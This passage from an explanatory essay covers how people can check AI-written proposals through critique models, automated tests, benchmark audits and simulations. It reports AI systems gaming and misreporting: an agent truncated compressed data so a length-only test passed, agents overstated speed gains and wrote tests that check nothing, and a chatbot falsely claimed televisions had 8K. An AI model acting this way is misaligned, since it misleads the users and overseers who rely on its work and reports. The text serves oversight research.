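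Suppose a correct finding saves 60 minutes, any finding takes 10 minutes to verify, and a wrong one wastes another 15. If p is the probability that a finding is correct, the expected net saving per finding is 60p − 10 − 15(1 − p), or 75p − 25 minutes. This is positive when p is above 1/3. A finding with a 50% chance of being right saves 12.5 minutes on average, while one with a 20% chance loses 10.

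If s is the saving, v the cost of verifying and w the cost of a false alarm, the tool should show the finding when

p > (v + w) / (s + w)

The threshold varies widely with the kind of finding. Only the first row of the table uses the costs from the example above.

| Kind of finding | Saved if right | To verify | Lost if wrong | Show above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 min | 10 min | 15 min | 33% |
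| Same bug, with a command that reproduces it | 60 min | 2 min | 15 min | 23% |
| Flaw that would cost ten hours | 600 min | 10 min | 15 min | 4% |
| Remark about style | 8 min | 10 min | 15 min | never |

Using the same likelihood threshold for every finding is the simplest option to build, but it is a poor choice. A finding that would take more time to verify than it could save is not worth showing, even if it is certainly correct. When the possible flaw is serious, a tool that shows only likely findings will hide some that the selector would want to see.

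The formula needs a realistic p, and a critique model that reports certainty about every finding does not provide one. The saving also depends on the selector, since a correct finding saves little if the person would have noticed the flaw anyway. The formula also treats each finding separately, but someone who has already read nine findings will probably read the tenth less carefully, so adding up the value of each finding overstates the value of a long list.

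### How much work the reviewer should do

Many current models let the user choose how much work they do before answering. More work costs more, so Shen and colleagues tested how the extra work affects code review. They collected 90 patches, or proposed changes to existing code, that AI agents had written to fix real issues in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Every patch had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. According to the corrected labels, 35 were correct and 55 were *plausible but wrong*, meaning they passed the available tests but were incorrect. Nearly all of the 55 failed stronger tests from a project called SWE-ABS, which derives its tests from the official fix.

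Three Anthropic models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. Each reviewer had the issue's text and the code, and could write and run its own tests, but had no internet access and could not see the official fix. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and to treat comments on things like style as optional feedback.

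| Model | Effort | False acceptance rate | False alarm rate | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | .67 | .06 | 4.4¢ |
| | Medium | .47 | .06 | 9.5¢ |
| | High | .45 | .06 | 12.0¢ |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | .65 | .06 | 2.3¢ |
| | Medium | .60 | .09 | 2.7¢ |
| | High | .49 | .09 | 4.7¢ |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | .78 | .06 | 0.2¢ |
| | Medium | .64 | .20 | 0.4¢ |
| | High | .51 | .11 | 0.8¢ |

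Raising Opus's effort from low to medium caught 11 more wrong patches at $0.41 each, and going from medium to high caught one more for $2.30. The smaller models gained more from the step from medium to high. Haiku at high effort rejected 27 of the 55 wrong patches, almost as many as Opus at medium effort, for about 8% of the cost. Haiku also rejected four correct patches to Opus's two, and the sample is too small to show whether they are equally accurate. Only the Opus hypotheses were publicly preregistered, so the results for Sonnet and Haiku are more tentative.

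Every setting accepted at least 45% of the 55 patches that the study counts as wrong. This rate may overstate how poorly the reviewers would work as a gate, because perhaps they were right to accept many of those patches. For 32 of the 55, the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, and it clearly requires that behaviour for only 6. Opus at medium effort accepted 17 of the 32 and 1 of the 6.

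Without the 32, Opus at medium effort accepted 9 of the remaining 23, or 39%. That is still a high rate, but there are now too few patches to show that high effort beats low effort for any of the models. The sorting into required and not required is also uncertain, because Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, did it after the results were known, and no person checked it. An AI agent running Opus 5.5 also carried out the statistical analysis and drafted the paper. The authors had a commercial interest too. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that includes an AI code reviewer, and another of the three authors belongs to the same organisation. The data and analysis code are public, so others can check the calculations.

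Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect that the stronger test checks for but passed the patch anyway. A selector who reads only the "pass" or "fail" verdict would miss these descriptions. The reviewer may have had a good reason to pass the patch, since the issue may not have required the behaviour being tested, but the selector might know better than the reviewer whether the defect matters.

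Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix also has, and only one clearly described a defect that does not occur. By this count, these reviewers rarely rejected good code because of an invented problem, though again only AI models sorted the rejections.

Django is public, so the models may have seen the official fixes during training. Given only the issue's text, Opus reproduced every line of the fix that was not already in that text for 38 of 67 issues. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for those 38 issues, compared with 27% for the others. It may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it had memorised, or those issues may be harder to review. A company reviewing its own private code could see quite different error rates.

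### When the critic is weaker than the writer

Saunders and colleagues used the same model as both writer and critic. Selectors often have no stronger model to use as a critic. A weaker critic could still be useful if finding a flaw is easier than producing a good answer. For example, a person who can't solve a problem may still notice that a solution ignores one of the conditions.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticise a larger model's answers, which the larger model then revised. On a test of following precise instructions, the larger model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On difficult science questions, it rose from 50.5% to 52.0%. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, the critic could solve only 40% by itself, yet the larger model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75%, a gain of two problems that could easily be chance.

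The experiments do not fully separate the value of the critique from the value of a second try, because they compared revised answers with fresh ones and never had the larger model revise without a critique. The researchers gave the larger model 16 attempts at each instruction-following task and counted a success if any attempt was right. It succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks by itself and 90.8% with critiques. When the researchers selected critiques that had made a correct answer worse, wherever such a critique existed, it still succeeded on 88.0%, so most of the gain on these tasks may come simply from revising. On the science questions, however, the model succeeded on 83.3% with the same kind of harmful critique, slightly below the 83.8% it achieved by itself.

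A small critic can also guide a larger system while it works. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to inspect a coding agent's progress every few steps and give general advice, such as pointing out that the agent was repeating a failed command. Their best critic raised six larger agents' success rates on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16 percentage points. However, the method relied on a much stronger model for training, because the critics learned by imitating the advice of Claude Opus 4.6. A 4-billion-parameter critic without this training raised one agent's success rate only from 8.8% to 10.2%. With Opus 4.6 itself as the critic, that agent reached 26.8%, but the cost per task rose from 5 cents to 28 cents.

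Stronger critics generally help more. *A-ProS* (2026) used three critic models to help GPT-4 and GPT-5 debug their solutions to competitive programming problems. The critics ranked in the same order for both models, but the benefit of a better critic levelled off for GPT-5, the stronger of the two.

Weak critics can also do harm. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered 17 to a mathematics problem. The reviewer cited a real theorem about circles in triangles to argue that the number must be smaller, and the model changed its answer to 7. The weakest reviewer in the study often made the opposite mistake. It restated the solution in polished language and declared it correct without checking it. The researchers chose these cases for their clarity, so the examples do not show how common such failures are.

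All of these experiments measured whether another model's work improved, but a selector needs to know whether a given proposal is good. A critic can help another model improve its work and still be poor at judging whether that work is good. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained critics on school mathematics problems and at first rewarded them according to the revised answers. When the reward depended only on whether the revised answer was right, the critics became too cautious and left many errors in place. When it gave extra credit for turning a wrong answer into a right one, they also pushed the writer to abandon correct answers. In both cases the critics got better at judging either correct answers or incorrect ones, and worse at judging the other kind. Xi and colleagues propose training the critic first to judge correctness and then to give useful advice, while continuing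 to reward correct judgments.

The results with 16 attempts are even further from a selector's situation, because one right answer among the 16 is enough to count as a success, and a selector would still have to work out which answer that is.

### Why silence from a critic is weak evidence

Suppose a selector gives the file function to a critique model, and it reports no problems. This is only weak evidence that the function is good. With the error rates of Opus at medium effort, used in the earlier example of 600 proposals, an acceptance only halves the odds that a proposal is bad, while a rejection multiplies them by almost nine. Any tool that misses many flaws and rarely raises a false alarm has this imbalance.

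The selector can also check a finding directly. Running one line of Python shows that CriticGPT was right about the neighbouring directory, whatever its general error rate. When a critique model reports no flaws, the selector has no specific claim to check and can rely only on the model's track record.

A reviewer may accept a flawed patch after barely examining it. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 of the 90 Django patches without any of the intermediate reasoning that such models normally write before they answer, and 6 of the 18 were wrong. Shen and colleagues found that every review without such reasoning, from any of the models, accepted the patch. A reviewer may also notice the flaw but decide that it doesn't matter, as in the 111 reviews that described the defect and still accepted the patch.

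The tool may also have found possible flaws and not reported them. With a threshold of one in three, it hides any finding that has a 30% chance of being right. If it hides five of these and they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. So a tool tuned for precision can give a clean review to a proposal that is probably flawed. This is a reason to lower the threshold when missing a flaw would have serious consequences, or at least to have the tool report how many findings it hid.

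Running the same model again may not change its verdict. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort, every verdict stayed the same.

A critic's failure to find a flaw can be more informative when the question is narrower. The selector can ask the critic to find a path outside "/safedir" that the file function will open, and to list every path it tried, instead of asking whether the function is secure. If the critic finds no such path, the list shows what it ruled out. If the list contains "/etc/passwd" and several paths with ".." but no directory with a name similar to "/safedir", the critic hasn't tested for the original flaw. Only a selector who has thought of such directories will notice that they are missing.

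## Running automated tests on a proposal

A critic's list of suspicious paths is useful only if someone finds out what the function does with them. A test does this by running the proposal. It consists of an input (for the file function, a path), an execution (a call to the function) and an oracle (a statement of what the function should do with that path).

| Input | What should happen | What happens | Result |
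|---|---|---|---|
| "/safedir/report.txt" | The function opens the file | It opens the file | Pass |
| "/etc/passwd" | It refuses | It refuses | Pass |
| "/safedir/../etc/passwd" | It refuses | It refuses | Pass |
| "/safedir_private/keys" | It refuses | It opens the file | Fail |

A careful programmer would probably write the three tests that pass, including the one with "..", and stop there.

The failing test also needs "/safedir_private/keys" to exist and the account that runs the tests to be able to read it. If the file is missing, Python raises an error when the function tries to open it, and a test that counts any error as a refusal passes. If the account can't read the file, trying to open it raises `PermissionError`, the same error that the function raises when it refuses a path. Either way, the test passes even though the function's own check let the request through.

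### Where the expected results come from

The tests in the table are *example tests*, in which a person wrote down the right result for each input. A selector can read and judge one in seconds, but a set of them covers only the inputs that somebody thought of.

In *property-based testing*, a single rule replaces the separate answers, and a program generates the inputs. A suitable rule for the file function is that any file it opens must really be inside "/safedir":

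```python
def rule_holds(path):
    try:
        f = open_safe(path)
    except OSError:              # refused, or nothing to open
        return True
    real = os.path.realpath(f.name)
    return os.path.commonpath([real, "/safedir"]) == "/safedir"
```

Because `realpath` follows links, this rule covers the function's flaw with links as well as its flaw with similar names, and a tester can write the rule without thinking of either flaw. But a function that refuses every request also satisfies the rule, so the tester needs a second rule, for example that the function must open every readable file inside "/safedir".

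The choice of inputs matters just as much. If the generator strings together random lower-case letters and slashes, the chance that a path begins with "/safedir" is 1 in 27⁸, or about 1 in 282 billion, so the test will almost never reach the flaw. A better generator starts from valid paths, alters them slightly and creates the files it needs. It can insert "..", add a link or add a character to a directory's name. Adding one character after "/safedir" produces a neighbouring directory.

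The expected results can also come from a second program, the *reference version*. The tester runs both programs on the same inputs and looks for differences. If a proposal should make a program faster and change nothing else, the old program can be the reference. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 30 speed improvements that AI coding agents had written and projects had accepted into their code. They generated tests for the changed lines and ran them on the code before and after each change. The outputs differed for 24 of the 30. The difference was intended or harmless in ten cases, but in the other 14 the description of the change did not mention it. For example, one agent replaced a search through a list of keys with a faster method that misses keys inserted in descending order.

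When two versions of a program behave differently, the difference does not show which one is right. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that is documented to return 0 for the wrong kind of input, but the human developer's version returns −1. Three AI models wrote versions that return 0. Their code had other faults, but a comparison with the human version would have counted this documented behavior against them. Such ambiguous differences seem to be common. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier project compared AI-written patches with the official ones and could confirm that only 28.6% of the differing patches it reviewed were incorrect. For most of them, it could not determine whether the patch was correct.

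Two proposals can also serve as references for each other. The versions of the file function that use "/safedir" and "/safedir/" look almost identical, but they behave differently on "/safedir_private/keys". A selector who sees that difference only has to decide whether the function should open this file, and doesn't need to know Python to do so.

### Checking the tests themselves

*Coverage* is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. The tests on "/safedir/report.txt" and "/etc/passwd" together run every line of the file function, so coverage is 100%, but the function still has the flaw. Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because a line that no test has run could do anything.

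*Mutation testing* is stricter. A program makes small changes to the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. If every test still passes, the tests cannot tell the mutant from the original. Planted faults can measure how much a reviewer misses, and here they measure how much the tests miss. Four mutants of the file function give these results with the three ordinary tests:

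| Change to the function | Test that catches it |
|---|---|
| Remove the `abspath` step | "/safedir/../etc/passwd" |
| Remove the word `not` | "/safedir/report.txt" |
| Shorten "/safedir" to "/safe" | None |
| Lengthen "/safedir" to "/safedir/" | None |

Both surviving mutants change the end of the directory's name, so they point the tester to the flaw. The one that adds a slash is the repaired function, which shows that a surviving mutant can be better than the original. Such a mutant reveals a behaviour that the tests don't specify, and a person still has to decide what that behaviour should be. Other mutants behave exactly like the original on every input. No test can catch those, so someone has to separate them from the ones that matter.

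### What a pass proves

Property-based tests can produce hundreds of results, which makes it possible to put a number on a clean run. Let p be the probability that the function breaks the rule on an input drawn at random. The probability that n independent inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

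If a function passes 300 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce 300 passes in a row less than 5% of the time. Even a 1% failure rate means 100 failures a day for a function that receives 10,000 requests a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the tests used random letters, 300 passes give almost no information about how the function will handle real users' requests, and even less about how it will withstand an attacker, who needs only one input that makes it fail. Hand-picked examples give no such bound because they aren't random samples. The calculation also assumes that the same tests weren't used to select the proposal, as they are when an AI keeps trying until they pass.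 However large n is, the bound can't show that the function works on every input, which requires a proof.

One failing test, by contrast, is enough to show that a proposal is wrong, provided the oracle is right. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, works out what this asymmetry means for comparing two systems that repair programs. Suppose systems A and B each propose patches for three bugs. For one bug they propose the same patch, which cannot separate them. For another, only A's patch passes the tests, and for the remaining one, only B's does. Let *a* be 1 if A's passing patch is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and define *b* likewise for B's. The difference between their success rates is

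(a − b) / 3

More tests can only change an unknown patch's value to 0. If a test refutes B's patch, the difference becomes a/3, which might still be zero, so no number of tests can show that A is the better system. Somebody has to establish that A's patch is correct, for instance by reviewing it or proving it equivalent to a known good fix. Nafis met this problem when three test campaigns used 34.7 hours of computing without settling one comparison. A 0.8-hour rerun of the developers' own fixes settled it.

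### Retesting patches that had already passed

The tests in SWE-bench Verified come from real projects. The benchmark has 500 issues, and the tests for each include those that developers added when they fixed it. Developers write such tests to check their own fix, which is a different job from separating every right solution from every wrong one. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, set out to write tests that do the second job. Their procedure, which mostly used OpenAI's GPT-5, had these steps:

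1. The model read the issue, the official fix and the existing tests, and wrote additional tests.
2. It loosened any test that depended on incidental details of the official fix, such as the wording of an error message.
3. A program traced which nearby lines affected the changed lines or depended on them, and the model wrote tests for those that no test had run.
4. The model wrote mutants of the official fix that still passed the original tests. Three models then voted on whether each mutant was relevant to the issue and whether it behaved like the official fix.
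5. Where a faulty mutant passed the new tests, the model added a test to reject it. Where an equivalent mutant failed, the model loosened the test responsible.

Yu and colleagues ran the resulting tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked AI agents, all of which had passed the original tests. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

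One of the issues concerns Django, which starts a separate program to connect to a PostgreSQL database. Django has to give that program the password through an environment variable, a named setting whose value must be text. The official fix therefore converts the password with `str(passwd)`, in case someone has configured it as a number. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They failed a new test with a password that isn't text. The original test had run the relevant line, so measuring coverage would not have exposed the gap.

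This seems to be the general pattern. The tests from the opening steps rejected at least one patch for 190 of the 500 issues. Extending their coverage raised that number only to 198, and adding the mutants raised it to 251. The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

The 19.8% is the share of bad patches among those accepted, so it isn't the false acceptance rate. The 30 agents attempted 500 issues each, and 3,959 of these 15,000 attempts failed the original tests. If all of those were bad, the original tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 bad patches, a false acceptance rate of about 36%.

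That figure depends on the new tests being right. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests by hand, found that those for 53 of the 500 issues still required details specific to the official fix, and corrected them. Excluding those 53 issues reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2%. Even a corrected test may check behaviour that the issue didn't clearly specify. Shen and colleagues raised this doubt about many of their labels.

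Yao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by looking for a separate test against each patch. The test must check something the task asks for, and the official solution must pass it while the patch fails. An AI model writes the test, and another reviews it, judging what the patch should do from the task description alone. On SWE-bench Verified, this method rejected 61 of 805 passing patches by GPT-5.6 Sol, or 7.6%. The same calculation as before gives a false acceptance rate of about 24% for the benchmark's tests. The drop from 19.8% to 7.6% probably has several causes, since the model is newer and the standard for rejection is different.

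The method rejected far more patches on four other benchmarks. Across all five, it rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%), which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. It rejected 43.5% of passing patches on DeepSWE, a benchmark whose creators wrote its tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of borrowed ones. One rejected patch was for a task that required a compressed file to be smaller than another file. The AI's code cut off the end of the compressed data until it was one byte shorter than the other file. This made the compressed file invalid, but the patch passed the official test because the test compared only the lengths.

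Yao and colleagues also ran SWE-ABS on three of these benchmarks, and their own method confirmed only about half of its 248 rejections. The two automated methods disagreed on the rest, and no human judged which was right. Both sets of results show how much a passing result can miss. But both methods need an official solution, which a selector choosing among new proposals doesn't have, so a selector who wants stronger tests has to write the rules and expected results some other way.

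### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Automated tests can't practically check some hidden attributes. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether the people who run software projects would accept patches that pass the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them, and decided whether to merge each one or ask for changes. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

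The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that human developers had written for the same issues and that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these. Part of any rejection rate therefore reflects changing standards and differences of opinion, so METR divided each acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the patches' test pass rate, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, so it could easily be ten points too high or too low, and METR's error margins don't account for this uncertainty.

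The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor. Better tests could in principle catch the first two. Poor code is harder to catch with tests, because code that is needlessly long or ignores the project's conventions can still return the right result for every input. It causes problems for whoever has to change it later. A selector who cares about those problems has to read the code or have a critique model read it.

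The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the oldest dated from 2024, so the size of the gap today is uncertain. Part of the improvement in Anthropic's later models in the study was in code quality. The models were also at a disadvantage because each got one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally have asked for. The study supports only the conclusion that passing these tests did not make a patch ready to merge.

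### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also raise false alarms. If a test for the file function requires the exact message "outside /safedir", it rejects a correct version that reports "access denied", even though the programmer may never have seen that requirement.

OpenAI examined this issue in two audits in 2026. Its audit of SWE-bench Verified focused on 138 problems that AI models often failed to solve. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) and *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, from the news site The Decoder, report that at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark is surely lower, because models are more likely to fail problems with faulty tests. But the faulty ones in this group alone make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%.

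OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each one separately. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

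Some of the broken tasks can reject good work, either because their tests require details missing from the instructions or because the instructions omit or contradict what the tests check. Others accept incomplete work because their tests check too little. This last fault was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI also reports that the best models' pass rate had reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes could be due to weak tests, and others could be due to a model guessing or remembering a requirement that its instructions left out.

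METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample is small, but it was not limited to the problems hardest for models, so its rate of wrong rejections may be closer to what a selector would see with ordinary tests.

Sometimes a good proposal fails a sound test because of a fault in the system that runs it. AI models often reproduce a developer's fix word for word, and such a copy should pass. Nafis looked up these copies in an archive of test results. For bugs where both models had produced copies, the archive listed 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, compared with 2.5% of those by RepairLLaMA, a model for repairing programs. Comparing the two models by these records would underrate GPT-4 for reasons unrelated to its code. When Nafis reran 160 of the archive's other failures,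 147 of the 152 that gave a result failed again, so most of the recorded failures were real. A selector can make a similar check by running the tests on a known good solution. If that solution fails, the tests or the set-up need attention before anyone uses them to reject a proposal.

### Tests written by the AI itself

AI agents often submit tests along with their code. A model that misunderstands the task can make the same mistake in both, so the code can pass many tests and still be wrong. For example, a model that takes "inside /safedir" to mean "starts with /safedir" will probably test "/etc/passwd" but not "/safedir_private/keys", which its code would wrongly accept.

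Some tests don't check the proposal's main claim. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged speed improvements. In 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also ran on the old code. In 17 of those, the tests passed on the old code, so they would have passed even if the agent had changed nothing. Only two of the 30 changes came with tests that failed on the old code because it was too slow.

One agent, for example, sped up a function that finds the common part of several file paths. Its test required the function to process 100 paths in under 100 milliseconds. The old code needed about 41 microseconds, so it was already more than 2,000 times faster than the limit. Another agent reported cutting a calculation for a booking calendar from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, and it added a test with a limit of 2 seconds. That test would catch a return to the old method, but not a slowdown from 70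 milliseconds to one second.

Nine of the 30 changes brought no significant gain or made the program slower, and three more fell short of the claims in their descriptions. These proportions may not hold for AI-written improvements in general, because Qi and colleagues chose changes they could easily rebuild and measure, which favoured small changes.

There is a simple check for tests of this kind. A new test should fail on the code before the change and pass on the code after it. With the proposal's tests in place, the selector or a program restores the old code, runs the tests, puts the new code back and runs them again:

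```
git checkout main -- src/         # old code, new tests
pytest tests/test_new.py          # should fail
git checkout proposal -- src/     # new code, new tests
pytest tests/test_new.py          # should pass
```

| Old code | New code | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The test detects something that the proposal changed |
| Passes | Passes | The test gives no evidence for the change |
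| Fails | Fails | The proposal doesn't do what the test requires, or the test is wrong |
| Passes | Fails | The proposal broke or deliberately changed something |

A test that passes both before and after a change can still be worth keeping. If the change should affect only speed, tests of the program's results should pass on both versions. They help show that nothing else broke, but they aren't evidence that the program is faster.

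In *ADAPT*, Haratian, Akar and Tüzün (2026) gave an AI agent this check as a tool while it wrote tests. If a test failed on the new code, the agent learned that its expectation was probably wrong. If the test passed on the old code, the agent learned that it was too general. On 426 changes from SWE-bench Verified, the agent using GPT-4o produced at least one test that failed on the old code and passed on the new code for 62.0% of the changes, compared with 35.4% for an earlier system. With the newer GPT-5 mini, it succeeded for 89.9%.

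The check is limited because the agent treated the new code as the definition of correct behaviour when it wrote the tests. That is reasonable if a person has already approved the code and wants to protect it from later damage, but a selector who has not yet decided whether the code is right learns much less from the check. If the new code contains a mistake, a test based on it may require the same mistake and still satisfy the check by failing on the old code and passing on the new code.

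A test can also fail on the old code for a trivial reason, such as calling a function that did not exist yet, so the selector should read the error message as well as the pass or fail result. Even a test that fails on the old code for a relevant reason and passes on the new code can miss the flaw. In Perry and colleagues' study, the function opened any file until the programmer added the instruction about "/safedir". A test that requires the function to refuse "/etc/passwd" fails on that earlier version and passes on the later one, which checks that the path starts with "/safedir" and so still opens "/safedir_private/keys".

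## Simulating what a proposal would do

A test can show that the file function opens "/safedir_private/keys", but not how much damage that would do on a particular machine. A simulation runs a proposal in an imitation of the environment where people would use it and records what happens.

A *dry run* executes the proposal in a copy of the real system. A *rule-based simulator* calculates the effects from laws or rules that people have written down, such as how a reservoir fills and empties. A *learned world model* is an AI model that learns from examples to predict a system's next state from its current state and an action. *Simulated people* are AI models that respond as customers or residents might.

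| Kind | Hidden attributes it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run in a copy | Which files or records the proposal changes, how long it takes, what it breaks | What the copy contains and which requests reach it |
| Rule-based simulator | Shortages, delays and other effects that build up over time | The rules that someone wrote down |
| Learned world model | The likely effect of an action when nobody can copy the system | Accuracy in situations unlike its examples |
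| Simulated people | Possible objections, misunderstandings and reactions | How closely the model resembles real people |

### Running a change on a copy

Suppose an AI proposes a database command to remove inactive customers, and the selector expects it to remove a few hundred. Many databases can carry out a command provisionally and then undo it, which has the same effect as running it on a copy:

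```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2024-01-01';   -- 41,212 rows
ROLLBACK;
```

The last line discards the change. The count of 41,212 is enough to stop a selector who can't read the command.

For the file function, an engineer could copy the server, replay last week's requests on the copy and list every file that the function opened. This would reveal the flaw only if the copy contained a similarly named directory, such as "/safedir_private", and at least one request asked for a file in it. An engineer who copied only "/safedir" to save space would miss the flaw. Even a replay on a full copy would probably miss it, because honest users have no reason to request files from the neighbouring directory, so a replay that found no problem would be evidence about ordinary use but not about an attack.

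The results also depend on what the engineer records. If the engineer counts only errors, the flawed function can look better than a repaired one because it refuses fewer requests.

A copy can also do real harm if it is still connected to the outside world. For example, a dry run of a billing program could send real bills. Engineers therefore replace the mail server or payment service with a stand-in, but the dry run can then no longer reveal problems with the part they replaced.

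### From a starting state to a spread of outcomes

Suppose an AI proposes a hosepipe ban to get a town through a dry season. Before running a simulation, the selector fixes the starting state (650 million litres in the reservoir), the time horizon (20 weeks) and the outcome to record (how much water is left, or when it runs out). Fixing these first prevents anyone from later picking the horizon or outcome that makes the plan look best. The town uses 40 million litres a week, and the simulator applies one rule:

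water next week = water this week + inflow − use

Nobody knows how much water will flow in or how well people will obey the ban. The simulator therefore runs each combination of assumptions, along with a do-nothing baseline. All amounts are in millions of litres.

| Weekly inflow | No ban | Ban cuts use by 5% | Ban cuts use by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Runs out in week 19 | Runs out in week 20 | 150 left |
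| 10 | 50 left | 90 left | 250 left |
| 20 | 250 left | 290 left | 450 left |

The ban would leave 250 million litres, but a wetter season would leave the same amount without a ban, so a selector who saw only that total might give the ban all the credit. The fair comparison is between outcomes in the same row. With an inflow of either 10 or 20, the ban saves 200 million litres if people obey it and 40 million if they mostly ignore it.

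If the three inflows are equally likely, the weaker ban leaves about 127 million litres on average, counting the driest season as zero. Reporting only that average would hide the most important result, which is that the town runs out of water in one season out of three. In the driest season, the supply lasts only if people obey the ban, so the selector should next ask how to enforce it.

AI agents don't reliably run simulations this way by themselves. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents tended not to use a simulator. When they did, they often simulated only one possible future or overrode the result with overconfident reasoning. A selector who asks an AI to run a simulation should therefore specify the baseline and the range of assumptions.

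### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

A person who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, but the customer had to ask for this information. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. None of the three had it, but the chatbot claimed that two did.

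The researchers trained chatbots in two ways. In the first, a rater compared two conversations and immediately chose the better one. In the second, the rater first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the customer's purchase had the feature they needed. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the customers and raters and generated the outcomes, so no people took part in this training.

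Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with the finished chatbots in ten scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what, if anything, to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, all participants rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers also scored each decision: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and, for buying a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 would therefore score 0.8.

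| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before learning the outcome, but those who used the first one would have done better, on average, by buying nothing.

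The theory in the paper explains why even an imperfect simulation can help. As in Lang and colleagues' model, the customer weights the worth *G(s)* of each possible situation *s* by a belief *B*. Here that belief depends on the advice, while the simulator uses its own probability *P(s)*. In simplified form:

value at the time of the advice = Σₛ B(s | advice) · G(s)

value in the simulation = Σₛ P(s) · G(s)

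Suppose a purchase is worth 1 if the television has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. The television lacks 8K, but the simulator and the customer both start with a 20% estimate that it has it. A false claim by the chatbot raises the customer's estimate to 90%. The purchase's expected value then rises from −0.6 to 0.8 under the customer's estimate but stays at −0.6 under the simulator's. Training on the simulator's value therefore gives the chatbot no reason to exaggerate, even though the simulator's estimate is also wrong.

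This works only if the advice can't influence the simulator, so the researchers suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's instructions. A selector can likewise give a simulator the steps of a plan without the AI's arguments for them.

The study's participants learned the true outcome, and only after they had chosen, so the study does not show that people choose better when they see a simulated outcome before deciding, as the selector does. The simulation was also unusually easy, because the product table already showed whether a television had 8K. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with several stages and more complicated consequences would need a more elaborate method.

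### Predicting the next screen before clicking

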